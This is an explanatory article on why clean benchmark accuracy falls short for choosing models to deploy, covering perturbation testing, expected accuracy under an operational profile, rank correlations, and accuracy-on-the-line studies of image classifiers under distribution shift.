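# Why clean benchmark accuracy is not enough to decide on deployment, and how to test robustness by task and perturbation type

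## What clean accuracy measures and what a deployment decision needs

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known correct outcomes and a rule for scoring a model's responses. The items may be labeled photographs, exam questions with an answer key, or chores for a simulated robot arm with a program that checks whether the arm finished. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt describes the procedure as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, allowing anything on the training set, ranking the models on the test set, and letting model builders compete. MMLU, a benchmark for language models, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and chief executives have cited their company's score on it to shareholders.

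The main result reported for a model on a benchmark is usually *clean accuracy*, the share of items it gets right when the inputs are undisturbed. Buyers often use it to decide which model to deploy, but real inputs contain typing errors and readings from broken sensors, and some come from people who want the model to fail. Researchers have tested the same models with and without such disturbances in fields from photo classification to agents that operate software tools. The ranking by clean accuracy held in some fields and did not hold in others.

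### What the score estimates

Clean accuracy is the proportion of test items a model gets right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities this proportion can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another draw of questions would have produced another score. A model that gets 90 percent on 1,000 questions has a 95 percent margin of error of roughly two points either way. NIST found pairs of language models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

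Even when a model's benchmark accuracy generalizes, it does so only to similar inputs. The inputs the model receives in use may be of different kinds or come in different proportions. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can raise or lower accuracy. Many benchmark builders pick hard items on purpose, so a model may do better in use than it did on the test.

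Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that benchmarks built to challenge models are more like driving lessons than driving tests. An instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres to find weaknesses, while an examiner follows a protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving. Only the examiner's result bears directly on whether the candidate should have a licence. For a claim about future use, Zhao wants a definition of failure, a justified link between the test items and the inputs users will send, and a statement of uncertainty. Benchmark builders often omit even an argument that their test is a valid measure of its target. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 53.4 percent of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed included one.

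*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives a precise condition: evidence from a benchmark determines a decision only if any two candidates with the same evidence call for the same decision. In a small check on eight image classifiers, the evidence was the model's prediction on the clean image, whether it was right, and roughly how confident the model was. That evidence left a median of 22.7 percent of claims about robustness to corrupted images unsettled. Mansouri and Arai also prove that no statistic computed from the same evidence can settle them, so doing so requires new measurements rather than a reanalysis of clean scores.

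### Perturbations and where they come from

The new measurement is accuracy under perturbation. A *perturbation* is a defined change to a model's input or surroundings after which the correct outcome is still known. For example, misspelling "capital" in a question about the capital of France leaves the answer as Paris. Replacing France with Spain would test something else, because it changes the question.

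A *perturbation type* is a group of perturbations with the same mechanism, such as typos, sensor dropouts or outdated documents. *Severity* is a perturbation's strength on a scale the tester fixes before testing. *Perturbed accuracy* is the share of items a model gets right under a stated perturbation type and severity. *Robustness* is how well performance holds under a stated perturbation type on a stated task, so a claim of robustness needs to name both.

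A summary such as "fairly robust to changes in language" is of little use to a buyer, because a model's robustness can vary widely with the type and severity of the perturbation. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on 40 simulated tasks with 22 perturbations at three severities. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, kept only 0.4 percent of its clean success rate when a distracting instruction was added, but about two thirds under other changes to the instruction. Severity mattered just as much. Under motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5 percent of its clean success rate at the mild setting, 28.6 percent at the medium one and 2.2 percent at the strong one, while another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68 percent at all three.

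Chen and colleagues could trace these losses to particular perturbations because they used a *paired test*, which runs the same model on each item both clean and perturbed. Each perturbed run had a matching clean run with the same task and random seed. Without the pairing, a lower score might only mean that the perturbed items were harder to begin with.

Perturbations come from three sources, which call for different treatment. Ordinary variation occurs in normal use, as when customers write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", or a database returns its columns in a new order. Faults are breakages, such as a camera going dark or a network call timing out. Attacks are deliberate changes to inputs, meant to make the model fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure robustness to faults, changes in the operating environment and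 rewording, and leave attacks out of scope. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists robustness to engineered attacks as a separate property alongside those three. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction in its provision on robustness (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 covers unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

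The reason for separating attacks from ordinary variation and faults is as much mathematical as legal. Engineers can estimate from logs how often ordinary variation and faults occur, but attacks have no fixed frequency, because whoever finds a wording that defeats the model will send it again. The share of hostile inputs therefore depends on the weakness the test was meant to find. For this reason, a test against attackers starts from a *threat model*, which states what an attacker can change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the system. Without one, "accuracy under attack" has no definite value, since an attacker with unlimited power over the input can replace it entirely.

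### Expected accuracy in use

Suppose the inputs a model will meet fall into separate conditions, for example clean, misspelled, and accompanied by an outdated document. Write w for the share of inputs in each condition and a for the model's accuracy in it. Then

expected accuracy in use = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ, where the shares w add up to 1.

The formula comes from software reliability. In the basic form that Zhao sets out, the probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all inputs on which the system fails. Grouping the inputs by condition and counting successes instead of failures gives the version above. Reliability engineers call the list of shares an operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes how a team can build one by dividing the inputs into groups that do not overlap, so that inputs within each group are about equally difficult, and estimating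 the shares from a usage log.

Clean accuracy is the formula's value when the clean condition has a share of 1 and every other condition has a share of 0, which is a reasonable description of a laboratory.

Suppose model A gets 92 percent of clean inputs and 60 percent of perturbed inputs right, while model B gets 88 and 80 percent right. If p is the share of inputs that are perturbed, expected accuracy in percent is 92 − 32p for A and 88 − 8p for B, and the two are equal at p = 1/6. A is more accurate if one input in ten is perturbed (88.8 percent to 87.2), but B is more accurate if one in four is (86 percent to 84). Despite its four-point lead on the clean benchmark, A is the better choice only for users who have fewer than one perturbed input in six.

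For any pair in which one model leads on clean inputs and the other on perturbed ones, the same algebra gives

break-even share = clean gap ÷ (clean gap + perturbed gap).

For A and B, that is 4 ÷ (4 + 20), or about 17%. When two models have nearly the same accuracy on clean inputs, as is common near the top of a leaderboard, a small share of perturbed inputs is enough to reverse the choice.

Two of the robot-control models make a real pair of this kind. AVA-VLA succeeded in 95.00 percent of clean runs and 49.67 percent of perturbed ones, and CogACT in 94.00 and 58.33 percent. The break-even share is about 10 percent, so CogACT has the higher overall success rate when more than that share of runs is perturbed. But Chen and colleagues used only 200 clean runs per model, so AVA-VLA's one-point lead amounts to two runs, and CogACT could easily be the better model at every share. The perturbed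 figures also give equal weight to 22 perturbations, ten of them visual and only two related to the robot's surroundings. A warehouse with good lighting and slow network links would need different weights, which might change which model is the better choice.

The mix of inputs affects accuracy even when none of them are broken or misspelled. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9 percent on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2 percent on another. Its expected accuracy on an even mix of the two is 73 percent. Changing only the mix can move that figure anywhere between the two scores, a range of more than 35 points.

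How much a long list of known weaknesses should count also depends on the shares. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each appeared, on average, once in some 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, a model that fails under twelve rare perturbations may be a better choice than one that fails under one common perturbation.

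The formula's accuracy depends on its shares, which teams rarely know exactly, but a range is often enough. If between 20 and 40 percent of inputs will be perturbed, B beats A across the whole range, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change the choice. If the range is 5 to 30 percent, it includes the break-even point, and the team has to study its users more closely before it can choose. Some benchmarks already contain typos at roughly their natural rate, so adding a separate typo condition counts their effect twice.

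### Why a small drop can belong to a bad model

Testers often summarize the two accuracies in one number. The *absolute drop* is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, in percentage points. *Relative degradation* is the absolute drop divided by clean accuracy. For tasks scored by error, such as forecasting, it is the increase in error divided by the clean error. For example, a forecast whose average error rises from 2 degrees to 3 has degraded by 50 percent.

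Now add model C, which gets 50 percent of clean inputs right and 49 percent of perturbed ones.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 60 | 32 points | 34.8% |
| B | 88 | 80 | 8 points | 9.1% |
| C | 50 | 49 | 1 point | 2.0% |

C is the least accurate of the three models on both clean and perturbed inputs, so no mix of the two would justify choosing it. It still ranks best by both relative degradation and absolute drop because its clean accuracy is so low to begin with.

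Models like C exist. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) tested language models on factual questions in original and altered wordings. Flan-T5-XXL answered 13 percent correctly with both wordings, a relative degradation of zero. Mixtral fell from 39 percent to 36, a relative degradation of nearly 8 percent, but still answered almost three times as many altered questions correctly as Flan-T5-XXL. Ackerman and colleagues state that a model can be robust and perform poorly.

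They also object that the relative measure, applied item by item, is undefined when the model scores zero on the original wording and better on a variant. This happens often with harmless rewordings, and leaving such items out biases the average. They add that the measure treats equal losses and gains differently. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a loss of 87.5 percent, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a gain of 700 percent. Their replacement, a statistic called Cohen's h, gives the two changes equal size. But it is still a measure of change, and Flan-T5-XXL still ranks as the most robust model on those questions.

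Relative figures also depend on whether the tester counts successes or mistakes. Under perturbation, Model A loses about a third of its accuracy, while its error rate rises from 8 to 40 percent, an increase of 400 percent. Both descriptions are correct, so a vendor can pick the one that sounds milder. Reporting clean and perturbed accuracy side by side, with any drop as a supplement, avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues report their results this way, which shows that UniVLA scored lower than AVA-VLA in both conditions even though it lost fewer points (39 against 45).

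### Averages, worst cases and the cost of failure

Expected accuracy weights each condition by how often users meet it, which suits ordinary variation. It is the wrong measure against an attacker, who can produce the perturbed condition at will and so set p to 1. The choice between A and B then depends only on their accuracy under perturbation, 60 for A and 80 for B, regardless of how often that condition appears in logs of typical use.

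Worst-case accuracy can also be far below every average. Suppose a tester rewords each question in five ways, and a model gets 90 percent right under each rewording, so its average accuracy is 90 percent. Worst-case accuracy counts a question as right only if the model answers all five versions correctly. If the model misses the same questions every time, worst-case accuracy is also 90 percent. If its mistakes are independent from one version to the next, worst-case accuracy is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. If it misses no question more than once, worst-case accuracy is 50 percent. The tester needs results for each question to tell these cases apart, because the five scores are the same in all of them.

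*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise between average-case and worst-case measures called probabilistic robustness, which requires a correct result under all but a small fraction of an item's perturbations. It aims to avoid both the brittleness of models built for the average case and the excessive caution of models built for the worst. It suits settings where rare failures are tolerable and no one is deliberately looking for the inputs that cause them. The best case can be the right measure when the deployer controls the condition. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends the maximum score over instruction wordings to a developer who will choose one wording and build it into a product, with fresh items to confirm the choice. It recommends the average to a developer who wants to know how well a model copes with rewording.

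All these measures count failures equally, but some failures are often worse than others. In the earlier example, with a quarter of the inputs perturbed, A makes 1,600 mistakes in 10,000 inputs and B makes 1,400. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs $5 of somebody's time and an irreversible one, such as a deleted customer record, costs $5,000. If 2 of A's mistakes and 14 of B's are irreversible, A's failures cost about $18,000 and B's about $77,000, even though B is more accurate. Accuracy is a fair guide when failures cost roughly the same. When a few cost a thousand times more than the rest, the decision depends on how often each model produces those few.

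Some harms should not enter a trade-off. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and keep violations out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would look excellent on average. Zhao gives the example of accepting a customer-support model only if the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure per billing dispute is below 2.5 percent. The number is hypothetical, but the constraint is well formed because it specifies the kind of failure and the unit of use, and allows for sampling error.

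The harm from a mistake also depends on whether anyone catches it. In a comparison of older language models that Zhao cites, models tuned to follow instructions were right more often than their predecessors, but they declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. Human readers missed some of these errors. A hospital may be better off with a model that says "I don't know", even if its accuracy is several points lower.

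### Falling scores and changing orders

Testing a group of models on both clean and perturbed data shows whether their scores fall and whether their order changes. The fall in scores affects whether to deploy any of them, but only a change in order affects which one to choose. If every model loses 30 points, the ranking is unchanged, even though such a large fall can look like a reason to distrust it.

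A *rank reversal* occurs when the model that scores higher on clean inputs scores lower under a perturbation, as with A and B. For a whole list of models, a *rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Spearman's rho works from the distance each model moves. For n models without ties, with d the difference between a model's two ranks,

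rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's tau works from pairs. Take every pair of models, count the pairs that both orderings put the same way round (P) and the pairs they put opposite ways round (Q), and then

tau = (P − Q) ÷ (P + Q).

For example, suppose a fourth model, D, has 85 percent clean accuracy and 70 percent perturbed accuracy. The clean order is then A, B, D, C, and the perturbed order is B, D, A, C. Of the six pairs of models, A and B swap order, as do A and D, while the other four pairs keep their order, so tau is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33. For rho, A moves two places, B and D move one each, and C doesn't move. The squares of these moves add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36 ÷ 60, or 0.4.

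When models tie, the usual version of tau instead divides P − Q by √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)), where T and U are the numbers of ties in the two rankings. *State of What Art?* applies this version to language-model rankings.

Two rankings can be highly correlated and still have different models in first place, which matters most when choosing a model to deploy. Among four models, swapping first and second gives a Kendall's tau of 0.67, and so does swapping third and fourth, but only the first swap would change a buyer's choice. *BenchScope* (2026) reports an example from a ranking of more than 4,500 language models on six benchmarks. Dropping one benchmark produced a ranking with a tau of 0.946 against the original, yet the leader fell to fourth. That example changed the set of benchmarks rather than the models' inputs, but a high tau can hide a change at the top in either case. Anyone who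 reports a rank correlation should also report whether the top model stayed first.

Model rankings may hold up better than accuracy scores when the dataset changes. Hardt observes that through the 2010s, when image classification dominated the field, rankings carried over from one dataset to another remarkably well, while accuracies did not. He adds that rankings are less stable on the many-task benchmarks now used for language models, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

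Perturbation lowered the scores of all seven robot-control models by 34 to 45 points but changed their ranking little. Only CogACT changed places, moving ahead of two models that had tied with each other on clean inputs, so Kendall's tau, corrected for ties, is 0.78. π0.5 led in both conditions, with 97.00 percent on clean inputs and 62.68 percent under perturbation, so it also leads in any weighted average of the two. It is therefore the clear choice among the seven for a buyer who expects a mix of disturbances like the test's.

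Clean accuracy is not enough to decide whether to install an agent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent with 90 percent accuracy may be suitable where a person checks its work and inadequate where nobody does. Under perturbation, the best of these seven fails more than a third of its tasks.

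## Image classifiers on new photographs: where clean accuracy predicts well

Image classification offers the best evidence for choosing a model by its clean accuracy. A classifier assigns each photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. ImageNet, the field's central benchmark, has 1,000 categories. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how an eight-layer neural network's win on ImageNet in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom. Researchers then competed for a decade to raise scores on such benchmarks, with no guarantee that the top-scoring models would also do best on photographs from other sources.

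Under the standard theoretical bounds, a model's accuracies on two datasets differ by at most some measure of the distance between the datasets. If that distance is 30 points, a model with 90 percent clean accuracy could score anywhere from 60 to 100 percent on the new data, and one with 85 percent could score anywhere from 55 to 100 percent. A buyer therefore can't use the bounds to tell which model will be more accurate on the new data.

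### Three thousand models and a straight line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a much more regular relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy on shifted data (*shifted accuracy*) than the bounds require. They trained many models on one dataset, tested each on held-out images from that dataset and on a second, shifted set, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The more than 3,000 models ranged from nearest-neighbor methods and random forests to deep convolutional networks. They ran about 100,000 evaluations, including tests of checkpoints saved partway through training.

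Before fitting a line, they rescaled both axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1 and 97.7 percent into about 2. This stretches distances near the top of the scale, where each further point of accuracy is harder to gain. The rescaled points fitted a line better than the raw percentages, which can follow a straight line only over a limited range because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent.

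The table lists some of the fits. R² is the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | What changed in the shifted set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten categories) | New photographs, collected by nearly the same procedure (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
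| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs, collected by nearly the same procedure (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects (position and orientation of rendered objects) | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
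| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

The wildlife fits are looser partly because the scores are less precise. Miller and colleagues used a measure that weights every species equally, and many species had ten or fewer test photographs.

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating accuracy on the old images to accuracy on the new ones, but not off that line. Most models scored lower on the new images, so the line runs below the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal. When models follow such a line, their scores drop but their ranking stays the same, which is the pattern Moritz Hardt describes for the 2010s. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning," and stable rankings help explain why they were still so productive. A researcher who adopted the ImageNet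 winner usually got a better classifier for other photographs too, though not one as accurate as its ImageNet score suggested.

Miller and colleagues conclude that, where the line holds, the best model for the shifted data can be chosen by picking the best one on the original test set. Even then, an R² of 0.99 across models ranging from weak to excellent leaves room for the excellent ones to rank quite differently on the two datasets. Two of the most accurate CIFAR-10 models in the collection fell below the line on one set of new photographs and above it on another. Both had trained on extra images, so it is unclear whether the cause was the extra data or a bend in the line at high accuracies.

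### Why the points might fall on a line

The same paper offers a candidate theory, a deliberately simple model of data in which the line can be derived. There are two classes. Each is a round cloud of points in a space of d dimensions, one centered at μ and the other at −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ gives each input a weighted sum and decides by its sign. Its clean accuracy is

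clean accuracy = Φ(θ·μ ÷ (‖θ‖σ)).

Now let the data shift. The center moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ ÷ ‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term contains θ·Δ ÷ ‖θ‖, which is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. Two unrelated directions in high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this cosine is close to zero, typically about 1/√d. With enough dimensions, the second term becomes negligible and all the classifiers fall on the line.

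Miller and colleagues simulated a case with a slope of 0.7. On that line, a model with 95 percent clean accuracy gets 87.5 percent on the shifted data, one with 90 percent gets 81.5, and one with 60 percent gets 57. The drops are 7.5, 8.5 and 3 percentage points. None of these models is especially resistant to the shift, and the drops differ only because the models are at different points on the line.

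For this reason, Miller and colleagues recommend crediting a training method with robustness only if its models land above the line. Even then, both accuracies should be reported, because replacing some of the answers from a model on the line with random guesses moves it above the line while making it less accurate on both datasets.

With a slope of 0.7, a narrow lead in clean accuracy is also weak evidence of a lead on new data. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for some shifts, such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, every model trained in the standard way on the original data lies within one percentage point of the curve. Suppose they are right and two models have clean accuracies of 95 and 94 percent. The curve then puts them 1.3 points apart on the new data. If the first model is a point below the curve and the second a point above, the second is more accurate on the new data. With a five-point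 clean lead, the first model would still be ahead despite the same deviations.

The derivation assumes that nothing about the classifier depends on Δ. An attacker who knows the model can choose the direction that hurts it most, so the line can't be relied on to predict accuracy under deliberate attacks. Pretraining on other data can also break the assumption, but in a way that helps the model, if the pretraining data contain information about the shift. Miller and colleagues found mixed results. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or satellite images stayed on the usual line, but on the wildlife photographs they followed a different one. ImageNet models that labeled CIFAR-10 images with no further training lay above the line. Since most classifiers now start from a broadly pretrained model, a buyer should compare candidates with a similar training history before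 trusting a trend from 2021.

### Corrupted images

New photographs differ from old ones in many ways at once, whereas corruption benchmarks change one thing at a time. Researchers build these benchmarks by applying image-processing operations, such as blur, snow or added noise, to an existing test set and keeping its labels. They are paired tests because every corrupted image has a clean original. ImageNet-C is built this way from ImageNet, and CIFAR-10-C applies 19 such perturbations to the CIFAR-10 test images.

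The usual summary score is mean corruption error, the model's error rate averaged over the corruptions. Before averaging, evaluators normally divide the error under each corruption by a fixed reference model's error under the same corruption, so that the harshest corruptions don't dominate. A relative version uses the rise in error over the clean rate. Like other measures of change, it can make a weak model look better than it is.

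Averaging over corruptions also obscures how much better clean accuracy predicts performance under some corruptions than under others. Miller and colleagues found that a linear fit between clean and corrupted accuracy had an R² of at least 0.94 for fog, brightness changes, snow and five other CIFAR-10-C corruptions. For Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel value, R² was 0.44, so clean accuracy was a poor guide to which models would cope with a grainy sensor.

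Their theory suggests a reason. Neighboring pixels in real photographs tend to vary together, so images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A classifier can gain clean accuracy by relying on the low-variation directions, where images of the same class barely differ. Noise that is independent across pixels is equally strong in every direction, so it swamps the low-variation ones. If two models have the same clean accuracy, the one that relies more on those directions should therefore lose more accuracy under noise.

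Miller and colleagues tested this by making noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose to 0.93. That is good evidence for the explanation in this one case, but a buyer still can't use it to predict which disturbances will preserve the ranking of classifiers. The same corruptions also generally gave straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, for reasons the paper leaves open.

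*CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers under image changes of gradually increasing strength and again found that clean and shifted accuracy rise together. Larger models lost less accuracy under these changes. In one family of models, this was because the larger models were better classifiers to begin with. Once the analysis held clean accuracy fixed, larger models in that family tended to have lower shifted accuracy (a correlation of −0.36).

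### Tissue from another hospital

In the 2021 study, the line fit worst on Camelyon17, with an R² of 0.40. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, and the model must decide whether a small patch contains tumor. The shifted test set came from a hospital absent from the training data, where staff stained and scanned the tissue differently. Models with 95 percent clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent, the same as guessing, to 95 percent on the new hospital's images.

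Chance differences between training runs don't explain the scatter. When Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged the results, R² was 0.39. The relationship was even weaker with ImageNet pretraining, with an R² of 0.05. When they randomly altered the colors of the training images to imitate the differences between hospitals, average accuracy at the new hospital rose and R² increased to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over runs. However, all of the models then had fairly high clean accuracy, so the tight fit covers a narrow range.

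The test set may explain part of the problem. All the patches from the new hospital came from ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other, so the test has far fewer independent cases than images. Miller and colleagues simulated this with photographs of airplanes and cats, building test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of a few originals. The line fitted very poorly when each category had only one or two originals, but the linear trend reappeared when each had hundreds.

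Clean accuracy can also predict poorly because the clean test set is flawed. An earlier version of the wildlife dataset split photographs between training and testing at random. The cameras shoot in bursts, so some test photographs showed the same animal in the same place moments after a training photograph. Pretrained models all had similarly high clean scores, but their scores on photographs from new cameras varied widely. Splitting by date removed most of the overlap, and a usable trend appeared. If ten candidates score within a point of each other on a clean test, a buyer should check for this kind of leak before concluding that they are equally good.

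### When the line slopes the other way

In all these exceptions, clean accuracy is too little information for a buyer. Models with higher clean accuracy can even perform worse in use, if they raised their clean scores by learning something that fails elsewhere. The standard example is a classifier trained to distinguish cows from camels on photographs where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The background is a *spurious feature*, one that is associated with the right answer in the training data but not reliably in use.

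Models use such features even when they could classify perfectly without them. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trained a classifier on handwritten digits, presented so that the two classes could be separated perfectly without color. They added a background color that matched the class in most training images, then reversed the colors at test time. Test accuracy was lower when color had matched class more closely in training.

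Relying on a spurious feature lowers a model's accuracy on shifted data, but it doesn't necessarily reverse the ranking of models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, reversed the ranking by adding wrong labels. Their digit experiment started from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

1. They labeled each digit by whether it was below five, then flipped a chosen share of the labels.
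2. They colored the digits so that color partly agreed with the label. The agreement was 35 percent in one half of the training setup and 70 percent in the other, and training minimized the average loss over both.
3. They trained small neural networks of many widths until each fitted every training example, wrong labels included.
4. They tested the networks on fresh digits with correct labels, where color agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time.

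When few labels were flipped, the networks with higher clean accuracy were also more accurate on the new digits. When many labels were flipped, the relationship turned negative, and the network with the highest clean accuracy tended to be among the least accurate on the new digits.

The satellite experiment used larger networks and a natural shift. Sanyal and colleagues took five categories from FMoW and sampled the training images so that 90 percent followed a fixed pairing of category and world region, which made region a spurious clue to the category. They corrupted labels with probability 0.5. They trained about 400 models, starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet and varying the architecture, width and training settings, and tested them on images from later years.

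The relationship was reversed in models that fitted all the noisy training labels, but positive as usual in models that fitted clean labels. With noisy labels but no link between region and category, the correlation was almost zero, so the reversal required both the noisy labels and the link.

The breakdown also required the models to memorize the label errors. Among models that had not fitted every noisy label, clean and shifted accuracy rose together again, though less tightly than with clean labels. Some of these models had stopped training early, before fitting the hardest mislabeled examples. Others had stronger penalties on large weights or were too narrow to memorize everything. Sanyal and colleagues plotted all of them together, so the effect of early stopping alone is unknown. On the tissue images, however, stopping each model according to its accuracy on data from the training hospitals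 raised R² from about 0.4 to 0.77.

The mechanism is easiest to see for a linear classifier. A wrong label contradicts the real signal, so the classifier can fit it only by putting weight on irrelevant features that happen to single out that example. These weights do little harm while the irrelevant features behave as they did in training. Sanyal and colleagues prove a bound on the damage when they shift. Let k be the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, m and M the smallest and largest weights on them, g the average push of the shift against those weights, s the random spread of the shift, and C the largest score the classifier gives to any positive example. If mgk is at least C, each example that the classifier called positive changes to negative with probability at least

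1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(mg − C/k)² ÷ (2s²M²).

With m = M = 1, g = 0.25, s = 0.5 and C = 5, a classifier that uses 30 irrelevant features changes its answer at least 34 percent of the time, and one that uses 50 does so at least 89 percent of the time. More data can make this worse, because if the rate of labeling errors stays constant, a larger training set contains more errors to memorize. In a simulation with 20 percent of the labels flipped, larger training sets raised clean accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy.

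That simulation is weaker evidence than the satellite images. Sanyal and colleagues built its shift from the trained classifier's own weights so that it opposed every weight, which is closer to an attack than to a change of season. When they made the shift perpendicular to the weights, the positive relationship returned. Few buyers will encounter a training set as noisy as the satellite images. The experiments show that a reversal is possible with realistic networks, and that a model that has memorized a noisy, web-collected dataset deserves more suspicion than its clean score alone would warrant.

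### What an average over new images conceals

If models readily learn spurious features, it is unclear why the 2021 results showed a straight-line relationship between clean and shifted accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this is partly because the benchmarks leave out the shifts they were supposed to test. For example, if the cows in a shifted test set still mostly stand on grass, the test cannot reveal that a model relies on the grass to identify them.

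In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an optimization method called OODSelect to search existing shifted test sets for groups of images on which models with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. They found such groups, which sometimes made up more than half of the test set.

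A model can therefore have the highest accuracy on the whole set and still be the wrong choice for a buyer whose images all resemble one of these groups. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes a comparison of chest X-ray models in which some of the best at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at another.

The result matters because the groups are large and, according to the researchers, the images in each group share recognizable content. A search designed to find reversals will usually find some anyway, since a weaker model does better by chance on some images in any large test set. It is less certain how general the problem is. In the October 2025 preprint, the researchers wrote that the positive correlation is "often" a product of mixing dissimilar images, but in the published abstract they wrote only that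 it "can be" one. Under either wording, the 2021 result still applies for a buyer whose images resemble the whole test set, but a buyer with a narrower range of images, such as night photographs from one type of camera, needs to know how the models rank on those.

### Hard shifts and shifts that change the order

In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, a study of models for biology, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) separate the difficulty of a shift in the data from its effect on the choice of model. They trained 48 small neural networks at a time with different settings. They ranked the networks by error on validation data, which resemble the training data, and again by error on data that stood in for deployment. Spearman's rho between the two rankings measures how well a choice made on validation data carries over.

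For two properties of drug-like molecules, rho was between 0.44 and 0.77, and for one of them it stayed at 0.72 under a mismatch that the researchers created deliberately. Validation still gave useful guidance there, even though the deployment data were different. Rho was only 0.19 for predicting how cancer cells respond to drugs absent from training, and it was 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks.

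The low figures have different causes. On one protein task, which used variants of the enzyme amylase, there were almost no good models to choose from. In 18 of 20 repetitions, no usable network had a lower squared error than always predicting the training average. A buyer with this task needs better models, which no selection method can provide.

The other task, Hydrophobic Core, did offer a choice between networks, but validation scores led to the wrong one. The networks trained on poorly functioning protein variants, then predicted the performance of variants that were all better than the best one in training. The networks that did best in deployment were typically four times as wide as those chosen by validation score and had trained with about twice the learning rate. The network with the best validation score had an average deployment error of 22.92, against 20.58 for the best network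 available. Choosing networks by their number of parameters worked better than choosing them by validation score.

Nagarsekar and colleagues hoped to fix such failures with measurements of the trained network, including how sharply its training error rises when its weights change. But adding their main measure to the validation score made the choice on Hydrophobic Core significantly worse. A larger validation set would not have helped either, because all its proteins would have come from the same poorly functioning range.

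## Image classifiers under attack: protection against one perturbation type does not cover others

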